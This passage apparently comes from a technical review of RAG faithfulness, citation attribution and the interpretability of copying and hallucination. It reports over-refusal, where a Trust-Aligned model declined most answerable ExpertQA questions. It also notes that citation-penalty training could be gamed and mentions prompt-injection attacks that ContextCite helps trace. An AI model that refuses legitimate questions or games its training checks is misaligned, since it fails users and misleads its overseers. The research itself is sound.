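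The definition of sufficiency deliberately doesn't require the answer to be true, because a system has to judge sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer. Passage [1] is still sufficient for a question about blood pressure even if it has a misprint. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

One might expect a model to decline when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that adding documents often made models decline less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that is welcome, since the documents did answer some of the questions. The figures for Gemma, a smaller Google model, are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that it gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1%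 with insufficient context. (The second group may contain harder questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.)

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would avoid wrong answers but also lose correct ones. The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context correctly, for example by guessing between two options or filling a gap from parametric knowledge. Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes, but under the strict definition of contextual faithfulness, many of them are hallucinations even though they are true.

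Their own solution is a small statistical model that predicts whether an answer will be wrong, using the sufficiency label and the language model's confidence in its answer. The developer chooses a risk threshold above which the system declines to answer. Among the questions the system did answer, the share it got right was 2% to 10% higher than when using confidence alone, though there was no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

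### Teaching a model to refuse

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, build refusal into the score itself. Their Trust-Score is the average of three numbers:

$$\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(F1_{GR} + F1_{AC} + F1_{GC}\right)$$

*F1<sub>GC</sub>* measures citation quality much as ALCE does. *F1<sub>AC</sub>* measures correctness but counts only the expected claims that the documents support, so a model no longer loses points for omitting claims it could supply only from parametric knowledge. *F1<sub>GR</sub>* averages two F1 scores, one for answering the answerable questions and one for refusing the others.

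In their version of ASQA, the documents contain answers to 610 of the 948 questions. A model that answers every question has a recall of 1 on the answerable questions and a precision of 610/948, or 0.643, so its F1 for answering is 0.783. Its F1 for refusing is 0 because it never refuses. The refusal score, *F1<sub>GR</sub>*, is the average of the two, 0.39. A model that refuses every question scores 0.26.

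Song and colleagues then trained models on 19,000 pairs of good and bad answers, a method they call Trust-Align. These are results for Llama-3-8B on ASQA, where the ideal share of questions to answer is 64.3%:

| Method | Questions answered | *F1<sub>GR</sub>* | *F1<sub>AC</sub>* | *F1<sub>GC</sub>* | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with two examples | 1.5% | 28.6 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 39.4 |
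| Front | 99.1% | 41.6 | 62.3 | 66.1 | 56.7 |
| Trust-Align without unanswerable questions | 100% | 39.2 | 56.5 | 81.4 | 59.0 |
| Trust-Align | 56.4% | 65.5 | 53.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 |

Front, which learns to quote its evidence before answering, almost never refused to answer. Trust-Align didn't refuse either when its training data contained only answerable questions. Training a model to quote or cite well apparently doesn't train it to detect when the source contains nothing worth quoting, and CopyPasteLLM's recipe has no refusal step to help with this.

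Refusal training can also make a model refuse too often. On ExpertQA, which Song and colleagues kept out of training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered only 7.2% of the questions after Trust-Align. About 31% were answerable, judging from the score of another model that answered every question, so the trained model must have refused at least three quarters of the questions it should have answered. Its Trust-Score of 49.0 was still above Front's 40.5, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a useful system.

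On FaithEval's unanswerable questions, models that weren't specifically trained to refuse often failed to do so. Ming and colleagues told every model to answer "unknown" if the context lacked the information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so about 62% of the time, GPT-4o 60% and Phi-3-medium 7%, although Phi-3-medium did nearly as well as the best models when the answer was present. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best result was still only 71.8%.

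### Should a model obey a false passage?

FaithEval gives a model full marks for answering that branches float because wood is magnetic, if that claim is in the context. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, uses FaithEval for its faithfulness test, which rewards strict adherence to the context "even when that context is flawed". This is an odd measure of safety for users who want true answers. Long and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that a model trained to copy may reproduce incorrect source material, and they recommend human oversight.

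One argument for strict adherence is that a model may be unable to tell a false passage from an updated one. Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. A model trained on data from before the change would treat a passage giving nine as wrong, and correcting it to eight would mislead the reader. Bi and colleagues want strict adherence for this reason, and also for specialized systems that answer from a closed set of documents. If a company's policy allows returns for 14 days, the customer needs that number, even if 30 days is common elsewhere. Someone at the company is also responsible for the document and can correct it.

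That argument is weaker for a system that searches the open web, where nobody has vetted the documents. It also fits some test items better than others. Citizenships and presidents change, so a model has some reason to accept a surprising passage about them, but the reason wood floats does not change. Ming and colleagues chose science questions because their answers don't depend on context. This makes the experiment clean, but it also gives the model strong grounds for doubting the passage. I would be more comfortable with a high score on ConFiQA than on FaithEval.

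Bi and colleagues report that Context-DPO barely changed their models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and they recommend such training as standard practice. The TruthfulQA questions came without passages, so the result shows that the models kept their knowledge, but not whether they would still rely on it when a false document contradicts it.

The harm from repeating a bad source depends partly on wording. "Branches float because wood is magnetic" is false, but adding "According to the passage" makes it a true report of what the source says. The added phrase also shows the reader where the claim came from, and the answer stays within the context.

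A model can also flag a conflict between two documents and remain faithful to its context, since both documents are in the context. Strong models could already do this in 2024. On the inconsistent part of FaithEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "conflict" 94.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2%. But Ming and colleagues also found that the instruction to flag conflicts lowered accuracy on questions whose context was consistent, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

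A single false passage is harder, because the model can detect the error only from its parametric knowledge. A model that adds "this contradicts basic physics" is using knowledge from outside the context, and a strict scorer would call the remark a hallucination. Song and colleagues study complete reliance on the documents, but they acknowledge that in many applications a model is expected to use its own knowledge as well. A developer could allow for both by having the model answer from the passage and put any doubts in a separate, labeled note. The reader would then get the document's answer and a reason to check it, and an auditor could still compare the answer with the documents. ConFiQA's scoring rule and tests that accept only a single letter cannot credit such a note.

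## Did the model use the source it cites?

A model can cite a passage that played no part in producing the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the retrieved document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Citation correctness scores measure only support, and the finished text doesn't show how the model produced it.

In their Berlin example, an answer the model recalled looks the same as one it read from a document. Post-rationalization becomes visible only when the model picks a bad citation, such as a document about Berlin's nightlife chosen because it contains the word "Berlin".

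To learn more about whether a model used the source it cites, a researcher has to change the context and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues derive two expectations from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get the statement from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment tests the second.

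### Moving a citation with a few words

They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. It answered Natural Questions items from five retrieved passages. Wallat and colleagues then took a short cited phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and asked again. They counted how often the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase:

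| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the answer hadn't cited | 57% |
| Passage that the answer had cited for something else | 55% |

They conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. That seems too strong, partly because the rates count only the new answers that repeated the old phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total. For random passages, the 12% rate is 116 of the 936 cases counted, from 1,344 questions. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have added a citation to the altered passage while still citing the original one.

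### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters in each sentence and copied them into another passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but this time cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

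They made two improvements to the method. The first was to match claims. They found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original one, and checked whether that particular sentence cited the altered passage. The second was a control without the planted words:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{not planted})$$

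For relevant passages that the answer hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original context, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer. The effect was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID (another set of questions answered from Wikipedia) and 2.9% on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, though for QAMPARI it is closer to one in eleven. They don't know why the effect is so much smaller on RAGTruth, but its passages come from the wider web and its answers are longer.

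The control for random passages needed new runs, because a passage from an unrelated question might attract a citation by itself. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control matters most for passages the answer already cites. Suppose an answer cites passage [1] for the fall in blood pressure and passage [2] for rash, and someone plants words about blood pressure in passage [2]. The new answer will probably still cite [2] for rash. Loose matching, which accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, would count that as a success for the planted words. Even with nothing planted, loose matching would give a rate of 100%, because the test includes only passages that the original answer cites.

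With loose matching, Khan and Bhuyan found apparent post-rationalization rates of 79% to 90%, but subtracting the control gives −10 to −21 points. Any edit can change an answer, and when the control is already 100%, a change can only lower the rate, so the negative numbers don't mean that planting made citations more faithful. When they matched claims, the effect was 11% to 20%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

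Wallat and colleagues say they checked the citation for the selected phrase. That should avoid the worst of this problem, so their 55% may be sound, but they didn't run a control.

### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Because the starting model was the same, any difference should come from the extra training. These are the shares of claims whose citation followed the planted words to a relevant, previously uncited passage:

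| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant in two other versions of the analysis. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since an agent that cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for a correct answer.

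The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions that is half the original rate, so the experiment could have missed a smaller but useful improvement. The RAGTruth result is more precise, and its confidence intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.7 points for any agent.

All four models received the same five passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches over several steps. Using the same passages makes the comparison more controlled but less like normal use. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the models' rates are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

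Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. That would probably lower the measured rate. But a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage, without getting any better at citing what it used.

### What does a moved citation show?

A moved citation shows that the model's choice of source is sensitive to matching words, but not that the original answer came from parametric knowledge. In the Ledger case, the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and cited that article faithfully, then been misled by the planted words when it chose a citation the second time.

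Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could instead be citing the altered passage in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. They told it to answer from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the claim's words. They didn't check the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model might recall "Berlin" and then choose a citation by comparing meanings. Planted words wouldn't change which source it cites, but the citation would still be unfaithful. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many citations are unfaithful.

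Testing for parametric knowledge requires changing the fact in the source. Abbas and colleagues replaced a value, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have drawn on parametric knowledge. This happened in 8.2% of the cases they could classify for Qwen2.5-7B, and the rate ranged from 1.2% to 15.7% across six models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when the new year was 2 to 5 years from the original to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away, perhaps because a wildly wrong date is easier to reject.

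Some of their results also raise a problem for the definition. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, but for 191 of those 220, it followed the altered passage when it had one. Removing the passages would probably have left these 191 answers unchanged, which suggests that the passages had no effect, even though altering them changed the answers.

Wallat and colleagues don't say which result should decide whether the model used the source it cites. I would give more weight to the result from altering the passage, because readers need the answer to change when someone corrects the passage, whether or not the model could have guessed the old figure.

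### Removing passages and watching the probability

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures influence by removing parts of the context. It distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. The two can differ when a model misreads a passage. There may be no source that supports the resulting statement, but a contributive method should still identify the misread passage.

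ContextCite keeps the model's answer fixed and removes random sets of sentences from the context. Each time, it records the probability *p* that the model would give to the same answer. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if sentence *i* stays in the context and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context with 98 sentences.

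Suppose the answer "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg" has a probability of 0.9 when the context includes the sentence on blood pressure and 0.1 when it doesn't. Removing that sentence changes the left side of the equation from 2.2 to −2.2, so the sentence gets a score of about 4.4. The sentence on rash doesn't affect the probability, so it gets 0.

In tests on summaries and question answering, removing the sentences ContextCite scored highest generally lowered the answer's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by simpler methods, such as adding up the model's attention to each sentence. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the context as the most influential source in 85% to 99% of successful attacks.

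Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of the method. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may have little effect, so both could get low scores. The method can also miss indirect influence. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may depend on the first rather than directly on the context. With 32 removals, the analysis takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel.

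A supporting sentence can also get a low score because the model already learned the fact in training. If the answer about Drug A still had a probability of 0.8 without the sentence on blood pressure, that sentence's score would fall from 4.4 to 0.8. A reader who sees only the low score can't tell whether the sentence is irrelevant or the model had learned the fact in training.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions, providing a mix of passages from those documents and passages the models hadn't seen. For ContextCite and three other methods, the ranking of passages changed considerably after training, with agreement between the earlier and later rankings of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

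They consider this a failure because a supporting passage should keep its score. Under a causal definition, though, a lower score could be right, since a model that has learned the material may depend less on the passage. Their other result is harder to explain this way. When they adapted the scores to classify passages as already learned or new, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

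Abbas and colleagues found something similar when they used ContextCite to separate remembered values from values taken from the passages. ContextCite's ROC-AUC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer, whereas altering it makes the model choose between two answers. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without context worked better, averaging 0.79 across the six models. But much of that signal reflected the model's existing knowledge. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could already answer, the score was only 0.65.

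### Rewarding influential citations

The sources a model cites can differ from those that removal tests find influential. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the two expected documents. When the researchers removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, one of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. This is only one case, and a changed citation is weak evidence of influence. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports a broader comparison between the parts of the input that the model Qwen2.5-Omni cited and the same number of parts selected by a tracing method. Hiding the tracing method's parts had 1.7 times as much effect for documents and 3.1 times as much for audio, but there was no difference for video.

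Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to improve the citations themselves. For a statement *r*, a context *C* and a set of cited sentences *E*, the reward is

$$\text{reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the cited sentences are sufficient for the model to write the statement. The second term is low if the cited sentences are necessary, meaning that the statement becomes unlikely without them. A low second term raises the reward.

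With the same invented probabilities as before, citing passage [1] for the fall in blood pressure scores log 0.9 − log 0.1, or 2.2. Citing passage [2], which is about rash, scores −2.2. Citing both also scores 2.2, so the reward doesn't penalize the unnecessary citation. Chuang and colleagues had to limit citation length for this reason. When they trained a model on the highest-reward citations, they also padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences. Without this padding, the model learned to cite more text, and its citation F1 on one dataset was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

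The system writes a statement, generates ten possible citations for it, and keeps the one with the highest reward. On LongBench-Cite, this raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on about 2,000 examples of such choices gave 77.9 without the extra candidates, and doing both gave 79.1.

Those are gains in citation correctness, because GPT-4o scored whether the cited sentences supported each statement. Chuang and colleagues didn't test whether altering a cited sentence would change the statement. Their reward should favor sources that influence the statement, but it becomes weak when the model could state the fact without them. If the statement about Drug A has a probability of 0.8 without passage [1], the reward for citing that passage falls from 2.2 to 0.12. Trinh and colleagues mention SelfCite as a case where this ambiguity could mislead.

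### Using the model's internal computations

Qi and colleagues developed MIRAGE, which looks for influence in the model's own calculations. It has two steps.

First, it finds the tokens in the answer that depend on the documents. For each token, it compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the documents, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference. By default, it selects tokens whose KL divergence is more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer.

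Second, MIRAGE traces each selected token back to the documents. Suppose the model wrote "9" but would have written "12" without any documents. MIRAGE calculates how strongly a small change to each token in the context would affect the gap between the probabilities of "9" and "12". It then cites the documents that contain the most influential tokens, such as the top 5%. If the "9" in passage [1] has the most influence, the sentence gets the citation [1].

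This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models. It gives more detail than ContextCite because it can connect one word in the answer to one word in a document. But it measures the effect of tiny changes, which may not predict what happens when someone replaces a 9 with a 6. The default threshold is relative to each answer, so an answer written almost entirely from parametric knowledge would usually have a few tokens above it.

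MIRAGE agreed with people's judgments of support 83.4% of the time on a set of short answers in five languages, without using any human labels to set its threshold. This is encouraging, but the people judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it.

In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but the document it cited says that a code stops an alarm after it has started. An entailment model also matched the sentence to that document. MIRAGE, which is meant to find the documents that influenced a sentence, found no source. Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the sentence. But if the model misread the document, then the document did influence the sentence, and MIRAGE should have cited it. MIRAGE is right only if the sentence came from somewhere else, which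 Qi and colleagues don't establish.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* instead examines how the model produces the citation marker itself.

### Does exact copying settle the question?

A model can match a passage word for word without having used it, so the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the model was to write the same words anyway. Suppose a model gives each of the 11 words in "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks" a probability of 0.9 with passage [1] and 0.3 without it. The whole sentence is then 3<sup>11</sup>, or about 177,000, times as likely with the passage. But if "Berlin" has a probability of 0.99 with a document and 0.95 without it, a match is almost no evidence that the model used the document.

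Long matches between the output and the source can also mislead if the source is famous, since models can quote parts of Wikipedia from memory. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) changed models' internal states to switch them between copying from the context and recalling an answer. Copying was easier to induce than recall. If the passage and the model's memory contain the same answer, the output alone doesn't show whether the model copied or recalled it.

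Even when a model copies a long sentence from passage [1], we may not be able to tell where the most important word came from. The model could have taken the number 9 from parametric knowledge and the rest of the wording from the passage.

Some copy-based methods, such as the constraint that Signé and colleagues developed, ensure that the quoted words depend on the passage, but the model's conclusion might not. The model could conclude from parametric knowledge that Drug A works and then select the sentence on blood pressure to support that conclusion. A better test would change the passage to report no fall in blood pressure. If the model still concluded that the drug works, its conclusion didn't depend on the evidence it quoted.

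## What happens inside a model when it copies, cites or hallucinates?

Changing a passage and asking the question again can show that an answer depended on the passage, but not which of the model's calculations carried the information, or where they went wrong when the answer contains a hallucination. To find out, researchers record the numbers inside a model as it writes, and sometimes change them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

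A language model keeps a vector for every token in its text so far and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. A feed-forward layer then adds more, using only what that vector already contains. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, describe this as a running sum:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + f_l$$

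Here *x<sub>l</sub>* is a token's vector after layer *l*, *a<sub>l</sub>* is what the attention heads in that layer add, and *f<sub>l</sub>* is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The "9" in passage [1] can reach the answer only through attention heads, because nothing else moves information between positions. Feed-forward layers have no direct access to the passage, but they hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. Attention therefore works roughly as reading and feed-forward layers as memory, although feed-forward layers also process whatever the attention heads bring in.

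### Two ways of copying

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of attention heads that can continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the context contains "systolic pressure by 9", and the model has just written "systolic pressure by". The pair works in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token to the vector of the token after it. The vector for "9" now contains a trace of "by".
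2. In a later layer, an induction head matches the newest token, "by", with that trace and puts most of its attention on "9".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the model writes "9" next.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. Before the first step, the vectors for "9" and the second "by" share no information, so the model cannot match them.

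An induction head can also continue a sequence wrongly. The word "adults" ends a sentence in passage [1] but comes before "taking Drug A" in passage [2]. A model that has copied "The trial enrolled 412 adults" could therefore continue with "taking Drug A". Every word would be copied, but the association would be false, because passage [1] doesn't establish that all 412 adults took the drug. Matching several words instead of one would make this error less likely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but still dependent on matching repeated sequences.

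Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found two largely separate groups of attention heads. Token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the end of the next word or name, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word or name.

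To tell the groups apart, they used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". They took a head's output from a text that repeated the word and inserted it into a text that didn't. If this raised the probability of "ax" before the model had reached "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with average values. Disabling the strongest concept heads made models worse at translation and synonyms, but they could still copy exactly. Models without the strongest token heads could still translate but couldn't copy random tokens, though this result was less clear for Pythia, one of the four models. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads in Llama-2-7B and had it copy a sentence, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not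 without pleasure".

This is good causal evidence that wording and meaning can take different routes through a model. It also suggests one reason why models might get numbers wrong when they paraphrase. A model can replace "lowered" with "reduced" without changing the meaning, but 9 has no synonym, so the model has to copy it exactly while rewording the text around it. Feucht and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

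### Predicting hallucinations from copying and memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2025) tries to detect hallucinations by measuring how much a model draws on the context and how much it adds from parametric knowledge. It assumes that the context is accurate and relevant.

Their external context score applies to one attention head and one answer token. They take the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from the head, average the final vectors of those tokens, and compute the cosine similarity between that average and the answer token's final vector. A high score means the head attended to text related to what the model wrote.

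The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the next-token probabilities computed from a token's vector. The score is high if, for example, the probabilities favor "9" just before the layer and "12" just after it.

The hallucination score for a token *t* combines the two:

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{\,l,h}$$

*P* is the parametric score of layer *l*, and *E* is the context score of head *h* in layer *l*. *F* is a set of feed-forward layers whose scores correlate with hallucination. *A* is a set of copying heads, which tend to raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. The weights α and β are positive. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

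In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in answers without hallucinations than in answers with them. In the later feed-forward layers, parametric scores were higher in the hallucinated answers. The table gives ROC-AUC for a version of the detector that works on chunks of text instead of tokens. Dolly is a second collection of questions with accurate contexts:

| Model and dataset | Context score alone | Parametric score alone | Both | Best other detector |
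|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.710 | 0.618 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.723 | 0.661 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.755 | 0.638 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B, Dolly | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.721 |

Combining the scores helped every time, but on RAGTruth the lead over the best other detector was less than 0.02. The chunk version is also only partly internal, because it uses attention to choose a chunk of context but a separate embedding model to compare that chunk with the answer. Some of its success may come from ordinary text similarity, which also tends to favor copied answers.

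It's also unclear how far hallucination can be traced to specific layers. Sun and colleagues chose the number of heads and layers separately for each model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B, the token version used 30 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth and only one on Dolly.

Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that SAPLMA, an older method that trains a classifier on a model's internal vectors, performs about as well as ReDeEP on RAGTruth. The paper also finds that detectors of this kind do poorly on data unlike their training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that ReDeEP has to store full attention matrices. Their size grows with the square of the text's length, so a context ten times as long takes about a hundred times the memory.

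### Does the model miss the text or lose it?

Sun and colleagues also intervened in the model by replacing the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplying the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made truthful answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same changes to neighboring heads and layers. These interventions are crude, but they show that the chosen components affect the answer.

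Their method for reducing hallucinations strengthens the copying heads and weakens the chosen feed-forward layers when a token's hallucination score passes a threshold. On RAGTruth, it multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 and the layers' outputs by 0.2. Truthfulness improved modestly when GPT-4o compared 450 answers from each of three models with and without the change. It rated the adjusted model more truthful in 155 to 170 cases and less truthful in 97 to 112, with ties in the rest.

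A low context score could mean that the heads attended to the wrong text, or that they attended to the right text but the model failed to use it. To find out which was more common, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the span of context that received the most attention when Llama-2-7B hallucinated. In 77.5% of cases, that span contained the information that the answer contradicted. In a related test, it contained information from a truthful answer 65.2% of the time. So the model usually attended to relevant text but failed to use it. Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, but they don't test this.

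Parametric knowledge needn't be the cause either. One of their main examples is the ultrasound answer from RAGTruth that gives the wrong range of weeks. They present this as a conflict with parametric knowledge, but both ranges appear in the passage, so the model may have copied the wrong one.

### How does a model decide to cite?

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss traced what leads Llama-3.1-8B to add a citation. They gave the model a short document and a question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?" Once the model has written "Kampala", it can open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a period. They measured the difference between the model's scores for these two tokens.

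Each question also had a second version with an irrelevant document of the same structure. With activation patching, they took one internal value from the run with one document, inserted it into the run with the other, and checked how far the model's preference moved:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}$$

Suppose the bracket leads the period by 4 points with the relevant document and trails it by 2 with the irrelevant one. If inserting one head's output into the irrelevant run changes the difference from −2 to −0.5, that head has a score of 1.5/6, or 0.25.

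Van Dort and Heuss found no single component that determines whether the model cites. Many attention heads and feed-forward layers contribute, and citing is much easier to disrupt than to start. Corrupting one head in a middle layer removed over 60% of the citing behavior, but inserting a single head's output from the relevant run typically restored only 10% to 30%. They compare this to a set of conditions that must all hold.

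An early part of the process matches names. A feed-forward layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result reaches "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the internal vector at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The vector at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the model may decide to cite based on a shallow check that runs alongside the answer, rather than because it took the answer from the document.

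The experiment supports the name matching better than the wider conclusion. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could identify the relevant document by a matching name and had little need for a deeper check. A harder test would use a document such as "Uganda borders Lake Victoria", which contains the right name but not the answer. Matching names also can't explain how a model would choose between the two drug passages, since both mention Drug A. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

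They then scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, and multiplying those of a stricter selection of components by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations. Thirteen cases are very few, but the components clearly affect how likely the model is to cite.

On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, the model initially cited all the necessary documents and no others 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the components by 1.2 raised this to 2.4%. Van Dort and Heuss describe the gain as more than twentyfold, but the model still failed to cite the right set of documents for over 97% of the questions. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. At least some of these components therefore seem to affect the answer as well as the citation, which fits poorly with the idea of two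 separate processes.

### Is feed-forward activity a warning sign?

ReDeEP treats strong feed-forward activity as a sign of hallucination, but Dassen and colleagues found the opposite for citations. They had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write long reports from up to 15 documents, and measured activity inside the models as they wrote citation numbers. When a citation was correct, feed-forward layers in both models made larger changes to the model's internal vector, and attention heads put more weight on the first token of the input, which previous research suggests models use to stabilize information over long texts.

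They suggest that parametric knowledge helps confirm the evidence. In the drug example, a model that had already learned about the fall in blood pressure might match that claim with passage [1] more easily. But the size of a feed-forward layer's change doesn't show what the change contains, so the change could come from general processing instead of a remembered fact.

Both findings can be true because *ReDeEP* measures how much a layer changes the predicted words, while *FACTUM* measures the size of the change to the vector. The findings also apply to different tokens, since recalling a wrong dose is a different task from choosing a document's number.

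On the 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier using the *FACTUM* scores detected incorrect citations with a ROC-AUC of 0.737. The best classifier using ReDeEP's scores reached 0.613, and the best simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.671. The paper's largest reported gain, 37.5%, comes from a comparison with a weaker ReDeEP classifier that scored 0.536. Only a third of the citations that the *FACTUM* classifier flagged were wrong. The classifier predicts whether a source supports a statement, not whether the model used that source.

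### What changes when a model learns to copy?

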